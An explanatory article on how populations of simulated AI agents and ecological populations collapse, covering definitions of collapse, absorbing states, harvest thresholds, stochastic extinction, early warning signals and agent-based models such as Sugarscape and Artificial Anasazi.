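# Population collapse and irreversible failure in simulated societies of AI agents

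## Deciding what counts as collapse

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly describes a situation to such a model, has the model pick an action, and carries out that action. Since 2023, researchers have put groups of LLM agents into shared simulated worlds, where food eaten by one agent is no longer available to the others. Some of these populations are still active when the experiment ends, while others starve, fight or fall idle. Outcomes can differ even under the same rules. Of the five ten-agent populations in *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), two lost every agent and two lost none.

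Most of these worlds are open-ended environments. They set no final task, the agents keep acting, and situations arise that the designer never listed. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with the usual test of an AI agent, a closed setting with a predefined task and a narrow metric. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that in an open-ended simulation, researchers study the pattern of interaction itself. *TerraLingua* (2026), a paper about a grid world of LLM agents, defines the term more strictly, calling a process open-ended only while it keeps producing new structures, retains earlier ones and builds on them. Under either definition, there is no task score to indicate failure, so whoever runs the world has to decide beforehand what counts as failure.

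Agents in the early simulated worlds could not die, so their populations could not die out. The best-known of these worlds is a sandbox town whose 25 agents had memories, daily routines and neighbours to talk to, according to the survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025). The same survey describes a later world, modelled on Thomas Hobbes's political theory, in which agents start in anarchy and compete for resources. Designers then made it possible for agents to die. In the grid world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), standing still takes 1 unit of energy, moving takes 2 and reproducing takes 150, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies and is removed. *TerraLingua* adds old age. Its agents live at most 100 steps, so a population without births is gone by step 100 even if it has plenty of food. A *TerraLingua* run (one complete simulation) ends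 at step 3,000, or earlier if the last agent dies.

### What has to be lost

Ecologists and archaeologists have disagreed for decades about what "collapse" means. Cumming and Peterson (2017), in *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, reviewed 17 cases from societies, ecosystems and economies and proposed four conditions. The system must lose its identity, meaning the key parts and relations that make it the same system over time. The loss must also be fast (within one generation of the main actors), be substantial, and last longer than a generation. They don't set a single threshold for "substantial". People have used the word "collapse" for losses ranging from 60% of Detroit's population over 60 years to 99% of Newfoundland cod's spawning stock. Detroit's decline was arguably too slow to meet their definition, which allows about 25 years for a human society.

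Identity is the condition that matters most for a simulated population, because it depends on what the observer cares about. Cumming and Peterson accept that the same events can therefore be a collapse to one observer and a success to another. For LLM agents, at least four kinds of loss could count as collapse. Extinction means that no active agent remains. Exhaustion means that a resource, such as a fish stock or an energy reserve, falls to zero or becomes too low to renew itself, though the agents may survive for a time on savings. Institutions fail when agents stop voting, enforcing or following their own rules, which is why Akkil and colleagues score votes separately from survivors. Behaviour can also lose variety until every agent repeats the same few actions, even if the population keeps its numbers, food and laws.

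These losses can occur separately. In the fishing simulation in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), cautious groups sometimes starved because they caught too little, so extinction began without the fish stock being exhausted. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports both what physically happened to the shared resource and a derived measure of the reserve, on the grounds that a valid evaluation must clearly define what it measures and disclose how much its results depend on design choices.

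The results do depend on them. Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a world of five agents that pay energy for all the text they generate, earn energy by answering exam questions, and switch off at zero. A run ends after 30 rounds or when all five are off. In one condition the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, in the other to maximise the group's total, with five runs of each. If collapse means the end of all activity, none of the ten runs collapsed. Gupta and colleagues stop the clock at the first starved agent (or at a depleted stock), and by that rule all ten did, the competitive ones after about five rounds on average or sooner. Two further ways of counting follow from the per-agent figures that Hansen and colleagues give:

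| Measure | Own energy | Group's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which every agent was off | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Runs in which at least one agent switched off | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agents that switched off at least once, mean per run | 2.0 of 5 | 2.6 of 5 |
| Active rounds, summed over the five agents | 109 of 150 | 112 of 150 |

Fewer agents ever switched off under the selfish instruction, but total active rounds were slightly higher under the cooperative one because its agents spent resources to switch others back on. With five runs per condition and wide spreads, a gap of three rounds is not a finding in itself. But a paper that reported only one of the last two rows could make either instruction look better.

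*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which a community succeeds only if it survives and nobody starves. In an abundant fishery, letting the agents write their own laws raised the chance of success from 52.5% to 75.0%. The criterion works when there is enough food for everyone, but when the fishery cannot feed the whole group, it doesn't distinguish a community where one member starved from one where everyone did.

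### Absorbing states

Whether a loss is permanent is a separate question, which can be stated exactly using Markov chains. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. A state s is absorbing if P(s, s) = 1, where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step. A set A of states is absorbing if, from every state in A, the probabilities of moving to states in A add up to 1. The system may still move between states in A, but it cannot leave A. Extinction is absorbing in any world where new agents come only from living ones. Other absorbing states involve no death. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) describes a model economy in which trading concentrates wealth until the trades shrink to zero and the economy can no longer change.

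In a world with agents, P mixes the rules with the agents' choices. Suppose the agents in state s take the joint action a with probability π(a | s), and the rules then lead to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Then

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a).

The set A can be absorbing either because no action leads out of it under the transition function T, or because the policy π never picks the actions that would.

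*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without human resets, uses the word "absorption" only for states from which no sequence of admissible actions leads back to the starting conditions. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "trenches" for such states, from which no available control ever reaches the desirable region again. A lake with no fish and no restocking is a trench, because neither a better model nor a wiser law can bring the fish back.

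Kittel and colleagues also separate what a system does by default from everything its managers could make it do. For LLM agents the default is whatever the model produces, and a population can be stuck solely because of that default behavior. The clearest demonstration uses agents much simpler than language models. Vazquez (2026), in *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents*, simulated pairs whose joint activity happens only if both choose it in the same step. Each agent estimates how often its partner takes part, and offers less as the estimate falls. Once both have stopped offering, neither has grounds to revise its estimate, because it never sees the other offer. At one setting, 45 of 140 runs ended in this solitary state. None of the 45 recovered when left alone, although each agent still made a random offer in about one step in a hundred.

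Halfway through the run, Vazquez gave one agent in each pair a policy that accounts for its own effect on the partner's estimate, and 35.6% of the collapsed pairs recovered. In further runs, agents that would keep offering through a long unrewarded stretch and gave enough weight to the distant future brought back every collapsed pair. "No state is beyond recovery," Vazquez concludes. The agents' beliefs had prevented recovery, but anyone who saw only the runs without the intervention would have called the solitary state irreversible and attributed it to the simulated world.

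To test whether a collapse is irreversible, an experimenter can copy the method of Shaik and Venkataraman. They save the complete state of the simulator, try recovery manoeuvres from it, and restore it afterwards. If no manoeuvre succeeds, they label the state "irreversible". They describe these labels as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels seem to be an upper bound, because a failed search does not prove that no exit exists and a longer search can only shorten the list of irreversible states. The problem is worse where agents act through free text, since nobody can try every message, and a test can then establish only that no exit was found.

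Some states can be reversed only from outside. In the Energy Society, a switched-off agent cannot act, and only a donation from another agent revives it. The population can reverse the shutdown as long as some member is active and willing to donate. Once the last agent is off, only the person running the program can bring the society back. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that death is relative to the agent, because outside intervention may restore what the agent could never recover by itself.

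Outside intervention can make a fragile world look safe. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table. Without resets, the share of trials that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the targets moved closer to the edge. With regular resets, it stayed at zero. An operator who restores a dead colony of agents from a backup can hide its collapse in the same way. The run should end at the restart, with the intervention recorded, or the colony will seem to have recovered on its own.

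### Degrees of irreversibility

States range from easy to leave to impossible to leave. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who argue that artificial agents may need something like mortality in order to learn care, define irreversibility as proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change. For example, anyone can put the lid back on a glass jar, but restoring a shattered jar takes far more work. A terminal state is the limit at which no reasonable amount of time or energy is enough. They add a second scale, the width of the range of futures still open to the agent. Their argument is from physics, with no experiment behind it. A simulated world has only the thermodynamics its designer wrote, which makes the idea easier to apply because the designer can specify how many steps and units of the resource it takes to undo a change.

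Vazquez calculates that to revive a solitary pair, one agent must keep offering alone for about 0.74 of its memory time, or some 148 steps at the memory length used in most of the simulations. The required time levels off there, however low the agent's estimate of its partner has fallen. A quick recovery can still take a lot of energy. In the Energy Society, a donation revives an agent at once, but donors sometimes gave so much that they themselves switched off. A table of recovery requirements therefore needs separate columns for time and energy.

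### Delay and prevention in a three-state example

Suppose a population is healthy, depleted or dead, and death is permanent. In each step, a healthy population becomes depleted with probability 0.1. A depleted one becomes healthy with probability 0.3, dies with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays depleted.

Let h be the mean number of steps to death from the healthy state, and d the mean number from the depleted state. One step always passes, and then the count starts afresh from wherever the population has landed:

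h = 1 + 0.9h + 0.1d

d = 1 + 0.3h + 0.6d

The first equation simplifies to h = 10 + d and the second to 0.4d = 1 + 0.3h. Together they give d = 40 and h = 50, so a healthy population lasts 50 steps on average.

If the agents get better at recovery, so that a depleted population becomes healthy with probability 0.6, the second equation becomes d = 1 + 0.6h + 0.3d, and the solution becomes d = 70 and h = 80. After 100 steps, 28% of populations that started healthy are still alive, compared with 13% before. Death is still certain, because a population in either living state has at least a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of dying within the next two steps. The chance of surviving 2k steps is therefore at most 0.99 to the power k, which approaches zero as k grows. By step 500, fewer than one population in 500 is left at either recovery rate.

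Better recovery only delays a population's death, and there is a limit to how much delay the agents can gain from it. Even if every depleted population that does not die at once recovers in the next step (a probability of 0.9), the mean time to death is only 110 steps. Halving the probability of death to 0.05, with recovery back at 0.3, gives a mean of 90 steps, which is longer than the mean from doubling the recovery rate. If the probabilities stay fixed, death is prevented only when depleted populations never die or healthy ones never become depleted.

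*A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) points out that once a model includes a collapsed state with no way out, its long-run forecast is collapse with probability 1, however well the structure performs in the meantime. Useful comparisons therefore concern the period before collapse. Delaying collapse is worth most when somebody can use the extra time. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes the central banks of 2008 as buying time, since a slower breakdown left room to intervene before the system reached its lowest point. In a sealed simulation with no operator, 30 extra steps before collapse give nobody a chance to intervene.

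A population can avoid certain death even if its risk of dying never reaches zero, provided that the risk falls fast enough. Shaik and Venkataraman show for their robots that death is certain when the risk per step never falls below some fixed level above zero. Agents that learn might keep lowering the risk forever. If the risk of death at step t is 0.1/t², about 84% of populations never die. If it is 0.1/t, they all die eventually, although nearly a quarter are still alive after a million steps.

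The three-state chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. LLM agents carry memories, and a population that has survived three famines may behave differently from one that has had none. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits absorbing chains to the logs of LLM agents at work, tests this assumption and reports when the logs do not support the chain. Anyone who fits "healthy", "depleted" and "dead" to the records of a simulated society should run the same test before reporting a mean time to death.

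## Finding the point of no return: thresholds and chance in ecology

The three-state example used assumed chances of decline, recovery and death. Ecologists have studied what sets those chances in real populations for decades, and they describe two routes to extinction. A population can fall below a threshold size, after which its losses exceed its growth and it keeps shrinking even in ordinary conditions. A small population can also die out even when its average growth is positive, because a few deaths happen to come before the next births.

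### Two equilibria under a fixed harvest

Consider a fish stock of size S in a lake with a carrying capacity of K, the largest stock the lake can maintain. In the logistic model, the stock gains rS(1 − S/K) fish per period. The constant r is the growth rate per fish in an almost empty lake, and the bracket shrinks towards zero as the lake fills up. If a fleet takes a fixed harvest H in every period, the stock changes by

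ΔS = rS(1 − S/K) − H.

The stock holds steady where growth equals harvest. Setting ΔS to zero and multiplying by −K/r gives S² − KS + HK/r = 0, and the solutions are

S = (K/2)(1 ± √(1 − 4H/(rK))).

With K = 100, r = 0.4 and H = 7.5, the square root is 0.5 and the two levels are 75 and 25. The upper level is stable. A stock of 80 grows by only 6.4, less than the harvest, and falls back towards 75, while a stock of 70 grows by 8.4 and rises towards it. The lower level is unstable. A stock of 30 grows by 8.4 and rises away from 25, while a stock of 20 grows by 6.4 and falls further below it. Stocks between 25 and 100 therefore all belong to the basin of attraction of 75, the range of starting states that lead to it.

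Suppose a disease cuts the stock from 75 to 20 and the fleet keeps taking the same harvest. The stock then falls to 18.9, 17.5, 15.8, 13.6, 10.9, 7.2 and 2.4, and in the eighth period there aren't enough fish left to fill the harvest. The decline speeds up because every lost fish also reduces the next period's growth. The fleet could still save a stock of 20 by taking less than 6.4 per period. Five periods later, with 10.9 fish left, it would have to take less than 3.9. The point of no return therefore depends on both the stock and the harvest, and the longer the fleet waits, the more it has to cut its harvest.

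The threshold also depends on the harvest rule. A fleet that took a tenth of the stock each period would settle at the same 75 fish and the same catch of 7.5. But after the shock to 20, it would take only 2 fish, and the stock would recover. This rule has no lower threshold as long as the share taken stays below r.

Growth peaks at S = K/2, where it equals the maximum sustainable yield of rK/4, or 10 in this example. As the harvest rises towards 10, the stable and unstable levels move closer together, and they meet at a stock of 50 when the harvest reaches 10. Above 10, the square root has no real value, so no stock size is steady. A manager who aims for exactly the maximum gets the largest lasting catch but has no safety margin, because a stock that slips below 50 keeps falling until somebody cuts the harvest.

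Overfishing can look harmless for a long time. If the fleet starts with a full lake and takes 10.5 fish per period, 5% above the maximum sustainable catch, the stock takes more than 30 periods to fall from 60 to 40, because growth nearly covers the catch in that range. After 50 periods 35 fish remain, so anyone who stopped the simulation then would count the stock as having survived, but it runs out in period 61.

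Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, found a similar pattern in the Great Lakes. Fleets on Lake Michigan landed about six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940, with some fluctuation. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. One explanation is that the sea lamprey, a foreign predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, killed a few more trout than the population could spare. There were very few lampreys at the time, but the harvest was probably already at its sustainable maximum. In the model, the stock holds steady at 55 when a fleet takes 9.9, but it has no steady level if a predator takes another 0.2. Holling thought that without the lamprey some other unexpected event would have caused the collapse, because fishing had removed the population's capacity to absorb extra losses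 long before anyone saw a problem.

### Populations that need numbers to grow

In the logistic model, each fish reproduces fastest when the lake is nearly empty. In many species, however, growth per individual slows when the population is small, which ecologists call the Allee effect. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) lists some reasons. Scattered animals struggle to find mates, hunt in groups or defend themselves against predators. When the effect is strong, growth turns negative below some critical size A. A simple way to model this is to multiply logistic growth by (S/A − 1). With A = 25, a population of 20 dies out even if nobody harvests it.

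This threshold is harder to escape than the fleet's. Stopping the harvest rescues any surviving logistic stock, but not a population already below its Allee threshold. That population recovers only if someone adds individuals or changes whatever makes small groups fail.

The two equilibria meet and disappear at a harvest of 10, which is an example of a fold bifurcation. In *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, van Nes and Scheffer (2007) define a fold bifurcation as the point where a stable and an unstable equilibrium appear together at a critical parameter value. If the parameter changes in the opposite direction, both equilibria vanish at that point. A slow, smooth change in conditions can therefore have little visible effect for years before it causes a sudden collapse.

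Reversing the change that caused a collapse may not reverse the collapse, because the stock can depend on its history as well as on current conditions. This dependence is called hysteresis. Suppose the fleet is replaced by predators that eat cS²/(25 + S²) fish per period, with K = 100 and r = 0.4 as before. When fish are scarce the predators mostly eat something else, and when fish are plentiful they eat at most c. Holling describes this S-shaped response as common among predators with alternative prey. At c = 7.5 the stock is stable at about 75 fish or about 1.4, with a threshold between them near 23. If c rises slowly, the large stock survives until c passes 10.1 and then crashes to about 1. Bringing c back to 7.5 leaves the stock near 1.4, since that level is also stable. The large stock returns only after c drops below 3.8.

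Beisner (2003) distinguishes two meanings of "alternative stable states" in ecology. Some researchers hold the environment fixed and ask which stable configurations a community can reach, while others ask what happens as the environment changes. The predator example illustrates both. At c = 7.5, if a disease cuts the stock from 75 to 20, the stock keeps falling to 1.4, but it recovers if people add enough fish to bring it back above 23. A rise in c can cause the same crash without a disease, and no amount of restocking then works while c stays above 10.1.

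Several fisheries look like cases of hysteresis. Holling reports that lake herring and whitefish stayed scarce in parts of the Great Lakes after fleets reduced their fishing. He also reports that perch in one basin of Windermere, an English lake, showed no sign of returning decades after trapping stopped there in 1947. In the 1990s cod collapsed in the Northwest Atlantic, and authorities banned fishing. Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, saw few signs of recovery almost three decades later.

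None of these waters had an undisturbed counterpart for comparison, and conditions may have got worse in the meantime. Holling considers this possibility for the Great Lakes but notes that the herring declined in the early 1920s, before the main deterioration of the water. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) conclude that field observations can only hint at alternative stable states, and that a good diagnosis needs experiments and models. In a simulated world, the operator can easily run such an experiment by starting copies of the same world with different stocks, keeping the rules identical, and checking whether the stocks settle at different levels.

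### Extinction by bad luck

Extinction doesn't require a threshold. Suppose each individual gives birth at rate b and dies at rate d, independently of all the others. The first event in its life is a birth with probability b/(b + d), or its own death with probability d/(b + d). Let q be the probability that its whole line of descent eventually dies out. After a birth there are two individuals, and both lines have to die out, which happens with probability q². So

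q = d/(b + d) + q² · b/(b + d).

Rearranging gives (q − 1)(bq − d) = 0, which means that q is either 1 or d/b. If births outpace deaths, the answer is the smaller root, d/b. (The probability of extinction within n generations starts at zero and rises with n, and it can't get past the first root it meets.) If they don't, extinction is certain. A population of N individuals consists of N independent lines, and all of them die out with probability

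(d/b)^N.

With b = 1.1 and d = 1.0, the population grows on average by 10% per unit of time, but it still dies out with probability 0.39 if it starts with 10 individuals and 0.15 if it starts with 20. Extinction risk also depends on turnover. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the average growth rate is the same, but a population starting with 10 individuals dies out with probability 0.001, because each individual is twice as likely to reproduce as to die before reproducing.

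The formula assumes that the population can grow without limit. If it is capped at K individuals, extinction is certain even when b is greater than d. From any size up to the cap, a run of at most K deaths in a row would wipe out the population, and the chance of such a run never falls below a fixed positive number. The argument about the three-state chain then applies, and the only remaining question is how long extinction takes.

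To find it, let t(m) be the mean time a population of m takes to fall to m − 1. If births stop at the cap, then t(K) = 1/(dK), the mean wait for one death among K individuals. Below the cap, a birth may come first and send the population on a detour through m + 1, which gives

t(m) = 1/(dm) + (b/d) · t(m + 1).

The mean time to extinction from the cap is the sum of t(1) through t(K). The results below again use b = 1.1 and d = 1.0, so one unit of time is an average lifespan.

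| Number of individuals | Chance that this many founders die out, with unlimited room | Mean time to extinction, with this number as the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 35 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 328 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | about 17,000 |

Doubling the cap from 10 to 20 less than triples the waiting time, while doubling it from 50 to 100 multiplies it by more than 50. So ten-agent worlds with births and deaths will often die out by chance, and the same rules may look almost safe with a hundred agents.

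### How much protection numbers give

The waiting time grows near-exponentially only when each individual's bad luck is independent of the others'. *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes* (Lande, 1993) compares this case with two others. In one, called environmental stochasticity, good and bad periods raise or lower the whole population's growth rate. In the other, rare catastrophes remove a fixed share of the population at once.

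Let r now be the mean growth rate and V the variance that the environment adds to it. Under environmental stochasticity, the mean time to extinction for a population that starts at a large cap K grows in proportion to K^c, where c = 2r/V − 1. If r and V are both 0.1, then c = 1, and doubling the cap from 50 to 100 roughly doubles the mean time to extinction, from about 900 to 1,900 units. Under catastrophes, this time also grows as a power of K. If each catastrophe leaves 13.5% of the population alive and the growth rate between catastrophes is 0.1, the time grows faster than in proportion to K as long as catastrophes come less often than about once every 64 units.

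Lande's key quantity is the long-run growth rate, which is r − V/2 under environmental stochasticity. It is lower than the mean growth rate, r, because gains and losses multiply. A population that gains 50% and then loses 50% ends at three-quarters of its original size, although the average change was zero. If V rises to 0.2 while r stays at 0.1, long-run growth is zero, and the mean time to extinction is only about 77 time units with a population cap (K) of 50 and 106 with a cap of 100. Once long-run growth is negative, the mean time to extinction rises only with the logarithm of K, so a larger population delays extinction very little.

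Earlier ecologists had ranked catastrophes as the worst of the three dangers and bad luck that strikes individuals independently as the mildest. Lande found that in large populations individual bad luck does matter less than the other two, but that which of those is worse depends on their size and frequency. He thought the prevailing view was too pessimistic for populations with clearly positive long-run growth, though he added that many threatened species don't have such growth. His model has no Allee effect and treats each environmental disturbance as independent of the last, so a run of famine years can occur only by coincidence.

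Agents that all run on the same language model may also make the same mistake at the same time. If one confusing message misleads all of them, adding more copies will protect the population much less than the table suggests.

Immigration can undo a local extinction. Holling describes an experiment with predatory mites and the plant-eating mites they hunt. In an enclosure where both could move freely, their numbers swung more and more widely. When barriers slowed their movement, both persisted, which Holling attributes to mites from elsewhere being able to recolonise spots where the local population had died out. The certainty of extinction in a capped world holds for a closed population, so it does not apply when an operator keeps adding new agents.

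### Steady-looking populations that are certain to die

A population can look healthy and still be driven extinct later by a run of bad luck. Lande points out that a population with positive long-run growth tends to climb quickly towards its cap and then fluctuate near it for a long time. Its mean time to extinction therefore hardly depends on its starting size, unless it started very small.

Now imagine many copies of such a population, and look only at those still alive. Their sizes at first depend on how they started, but after a while the proportions stop changing. This settled pattern among survivors is the quasi-stationary distribution. The three-state chain has one as well. If a share x of the surviving populations is healthy, the share that is healthy after one more step, among those still alive, is

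(0.9x + 0.3(1 − x)) / (1 − 0.1(1 − x)).

Setting this equal to x gives x² + 3x − 3 = 0, so x is about 0.79. In the long run, 79% of the survivors are healthy and 21% are depleted, and about 2.1% of them die at each step. Those proportions are the same at steps 50 and 500, although nearly all the populations are dead by step 500. A graph of average health among surviving runs would be flat throughout, so it needs a second curve showing how many runs are left.

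### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A population that nears a fold may give some warning. In the fishing model, let the stock be a small distance x from its stable level. One period later, the distance is

x · (1 − r√(1 − 4H/(rK))).

The same square root separates the two equilibria. As the equilibria approach each other, the square root shrinks towards zero and the stock recovers more slowly from each disturbance. Scientists call this critical slowing down. The last column of the table shows the typical fluctuation (the standard deviation) of the stock if chance adds or removes about one fish per period.

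| Harvest | Stable stock | Unstable stock | Disturbance left after one period | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 60% | 1.3 |
| 7.5 | 75 | 25 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 9.6 | 60 | 40 | 92% | 2.6 |
| 9.9 | 55 | 45 | 96% | 3.6 |

Because disturbances last longer, they accumulate, and the stock fluctuates more. Each period's stock also resembles the previous one more closely, so the autocorrelation between neighbouring periods rises. In this model it equals the share of a disturbance left after one period, which rises from 0.60 to 0.96. At a harvest of 9.9, the stable stock is only about three typical fluctuations above the threshold, so chance would eventually push the stock below it.

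Slow recovery is also dangerous in itself because, as Schweitzer notes, the next shock may arrive before the system has recovered from the last. At a harvest of 7.5, a loss of 30 fish takes the stock from 75 to 45. The stock can survive a second loss of 30 after five periods of recovery, but not after three.

Dai and colleagues looked for these signs in budding yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their bodies, so they feed partly on sugar their neighbours have broken down, and they grow about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture into fresh sugar solution. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they kept one part in 750, which has the same effect as a high death rate. Cultures that started above a critical density settled at a steady level, and those that started below it died out. Of those that started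 near it, some survived and some died out.

The team repeated this at eight dilution factors to map the fold directly, whereas earlier tests had mostly used models to locate it. At a factor of 250, the yeast always reached a steady density. Between 500 and 1,600, it had both a stable density and a threshold, and the gap between them shrank as the factor rose. Above that range, every culture collapsed. The team confirmed that the gap was shrinking with a one-day salt shock, which cultures survived at low dilution factors but not at higher ones.

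The researchers then tested the warning signs by tracking the fluctuations of at least 46 replicate cultures for five days after they had settled. Relative to mean density, fluctuations more than quadrupled as the cultures neared the fold, and they began to increase around a dilution factor of 1,000, well before the collapse. Autocorrelation time, which measures how long a disturbance persists, rose from under two days to more than a week. Skewness (the lopsidedness of the fluctuations), which others had proposed as a further sign, showed no systematic change.

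This is good evidence that slowing down occurs near a real fold. It is weaker evidence that a manager would notice it in time, because Dai and colleagues compared many cultures at fixed dilution factors instead of following one population as its conditions worsened. People who run simulated societies can copy this design because they can save a world and restart it dozens of times, which a fishery manager can't do with an ocean.

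*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) comes closer to the manager's situation. Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years, compared it with a neighbouring lake, and saw warning signs more than a year before the food web finished changing. But the food web was already reorganising by then, so the signs may not have come before the shift began.

In theory, the same slowing should occur when a collapsed population nears the point of recovery. Clements and colleagues tested this in a computer model of the North Sea by reducing fishing to zero at various speeds. When fishing fell most slowly, a combination of autocorrelation and variation in body size gave a signal before more than 86% of cod recoveries, and a false signal in 13% of the populations that didn't recover. Because they picked this measure as the best of 15, these figures probably overstate its reliability.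 In survey data, three of the 15 measures gave repeated signals for North Sea cod, which seemed to be recovering, and none did for Western Baltic cod, which didn't seem to be.

### When the warning fails

Slowing down can be a false alarm. Kefi (2013) argues that it occurs in many situations where a system becomes more sensitive to disturbance, whether or not a tipping point is near. For example, when the fleet takes a fixed 36% of the stock each period, the stable stock is 10 and 96% of a small disturbance remains after one period, exactly as with a fixed harvest of 9.9. But under the fixed share, the stock has shrunk smoothly, has no threshold above zero, and recovers once the fleet takes less. Telling the two fisheries apart requires knowing the harvest rule.

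Large fluctuations don't prove danger either. Holling's main example is the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests that is extremely rare for decades and then multiplies until it kills most of the mature fir. He argues that these swings help the insect and its forest persist, because each outbreak makes room for young trees. So an observer should look for signs that a population fluctuates more than it has in the past.

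Some collapses come with no warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, a study of structured ecological models, explains that a system near a fold recovers slowly only from disturbances in one particular direction, and gives examples of models that collapse without warning signs. In a population of young and old individuals, for instance, the slow direction might be one mix of changes in both groups, and everyday disturbances may hardly push the population that way. Evers, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning signals of complex critical transitions in deterministic dynamics*, note that the usual argument for warning signs assumes small, continuous, random disturbances. Many simulated worlds have different patterns, such as long calm periods and an occasional famine.

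A sudden shock comes without warning. At a harvest of 7.5, disturbances to the stock are still shrinking by a fifth per period right up to the moment disease cuts it from 75 to 20. Earlier measurements could at best have shown how large a shock the stock could withstand.

Short records are another obstacle. Suppose an observer has 50 periods of data from an unfished lake and 50 from one with a harvest of 7.5. The true autocorrelations are 0.6 and 0.8, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so chance could easily hide the difference. The problem is worse near the tipping point, where the answer matters most. In later work with yeast, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports that measurements there had more noise relative to the signal and required longer observation. Cultures survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died at 1,600,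 and the researchers needed a fitted model to place the tipping point near 1,505.

Purely random extinction gives no warning. In a capped population with birth rate b = 1.1 and death rate d = 1.0, both rates stay constant and the population fluctuates in the same way until it dies out. A falling headcount means higher risk, but most falls end in recovery. The operator of a simulated world can still calculate the risk beforehand from the birth rate, the death rate and the cap, all of which they can measure.

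## What simulated populations without language models show about extinction

Birth and death rates are enough to calculate a population's extinction risk only if every individual faces the same odds wherever it lives. Agent-based models drop that assumption by simulating many individuals, each following explicit rules in its own location. The population's birth and death rates result from what those individuals do. Researchers used such models to study collapse long before language models could control the agents.

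Epstein and Axtell (1996), in *Growing Artificial Societies*, built one of the best known, Sugarscape. In the basic version, as the simulation-software project JuliaDynamics describes it, the world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with a current amount of sugar and a maximum. An agent looks as far as its eyesight allows, moves to the spot with the most sugar and eats it. Moving burns sugar at the agent's metabolic rate, and an agent that runs out dies. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*, it quickly becomes apparent that the landscape can support only a limited population. (*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* later put LLM agents into a world of this kind.)

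When Epstein and Axtell added sexual reproduction to their model, populations crashed in two ways. Some became so sparse that birth rates fell and they shrank further, which resembles the Allee effect. Others grew until they stripped the landscape of food. *Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies* (2021) uses a simpler model in which all agents are identical, each can reproduce alone, and every cell has the same capacity for food. Populations still oscillated, behaved chaotically and sometimes died out, so extinction doesn't require a shortage of mates or any weak individuals.

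*Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman, 2023) found that most of the later Sugarscape literature uses a popular version that covers only the first two chapters of Epstein and Axtell's book. The book introduces sexual reproduction after those chapters, so a "Sugarscape" result may come from a world without the rules behind these crashes.

### How much a good fit explains

Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002), in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, tried to reproduce an actual collapse, whereas Sugarscape has no real history to match. Ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples farmed maize in Long House Valley, Arizona, until they abandoned the valley around 1300. Researchers used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

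Each agent in this model, Artificial Anasazi, is a household of five people. It needs 800 kg of maize a year and can store two years' supply. If its store and expected harvest won't last the coming year, it looks for an unused plot that yields enough, and leaves the valley if there is none. Daughters start new households when they grow up.

An early version produced far too many people, but whenever the team changed the agents' settings to fix this, the population collapsed too soon. The rate at which households split may explain why. A household could split with probability 0.125 a year between the ages of 16 and 30, so one that lived to 30 founded about 1.75 new households on average. With a probability below about 0.07, it would found fewer than one, and the population would die out however good the harvests were.

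The team then let households differ in lifespan and fertility and tuned eight parameters, including the average harvest and its variance. The simulated population now followed the archaeological estimates closely, though it was too low for the first 200 years and too high just after 1100. Axtell and colleagues concluded that differences between agents were crucial to the fit.

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and disagreed. Janssen compared it with a calculation that leaves out behaviour and only counts the plots that could feed one household in each year. Including the households' behaviour improved the fit only modestly. Two parameters that adjust the valley's carrying capacity accounted for most of the fit.

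In the settings listed in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, a hectare in the north of the valley yields 821 kg in an average year at full productivity, just above what a household needs. The best-fitting settings cut this to 56%, or 460 kg, so only unusually good plots can support anyone, and the variance in yield determines how many such plots exist. The plot count fits best at almost the same productivity and variance. The rebuilt model also gives every household the same lifespan, so differences between households are unlikely to have been crucial.

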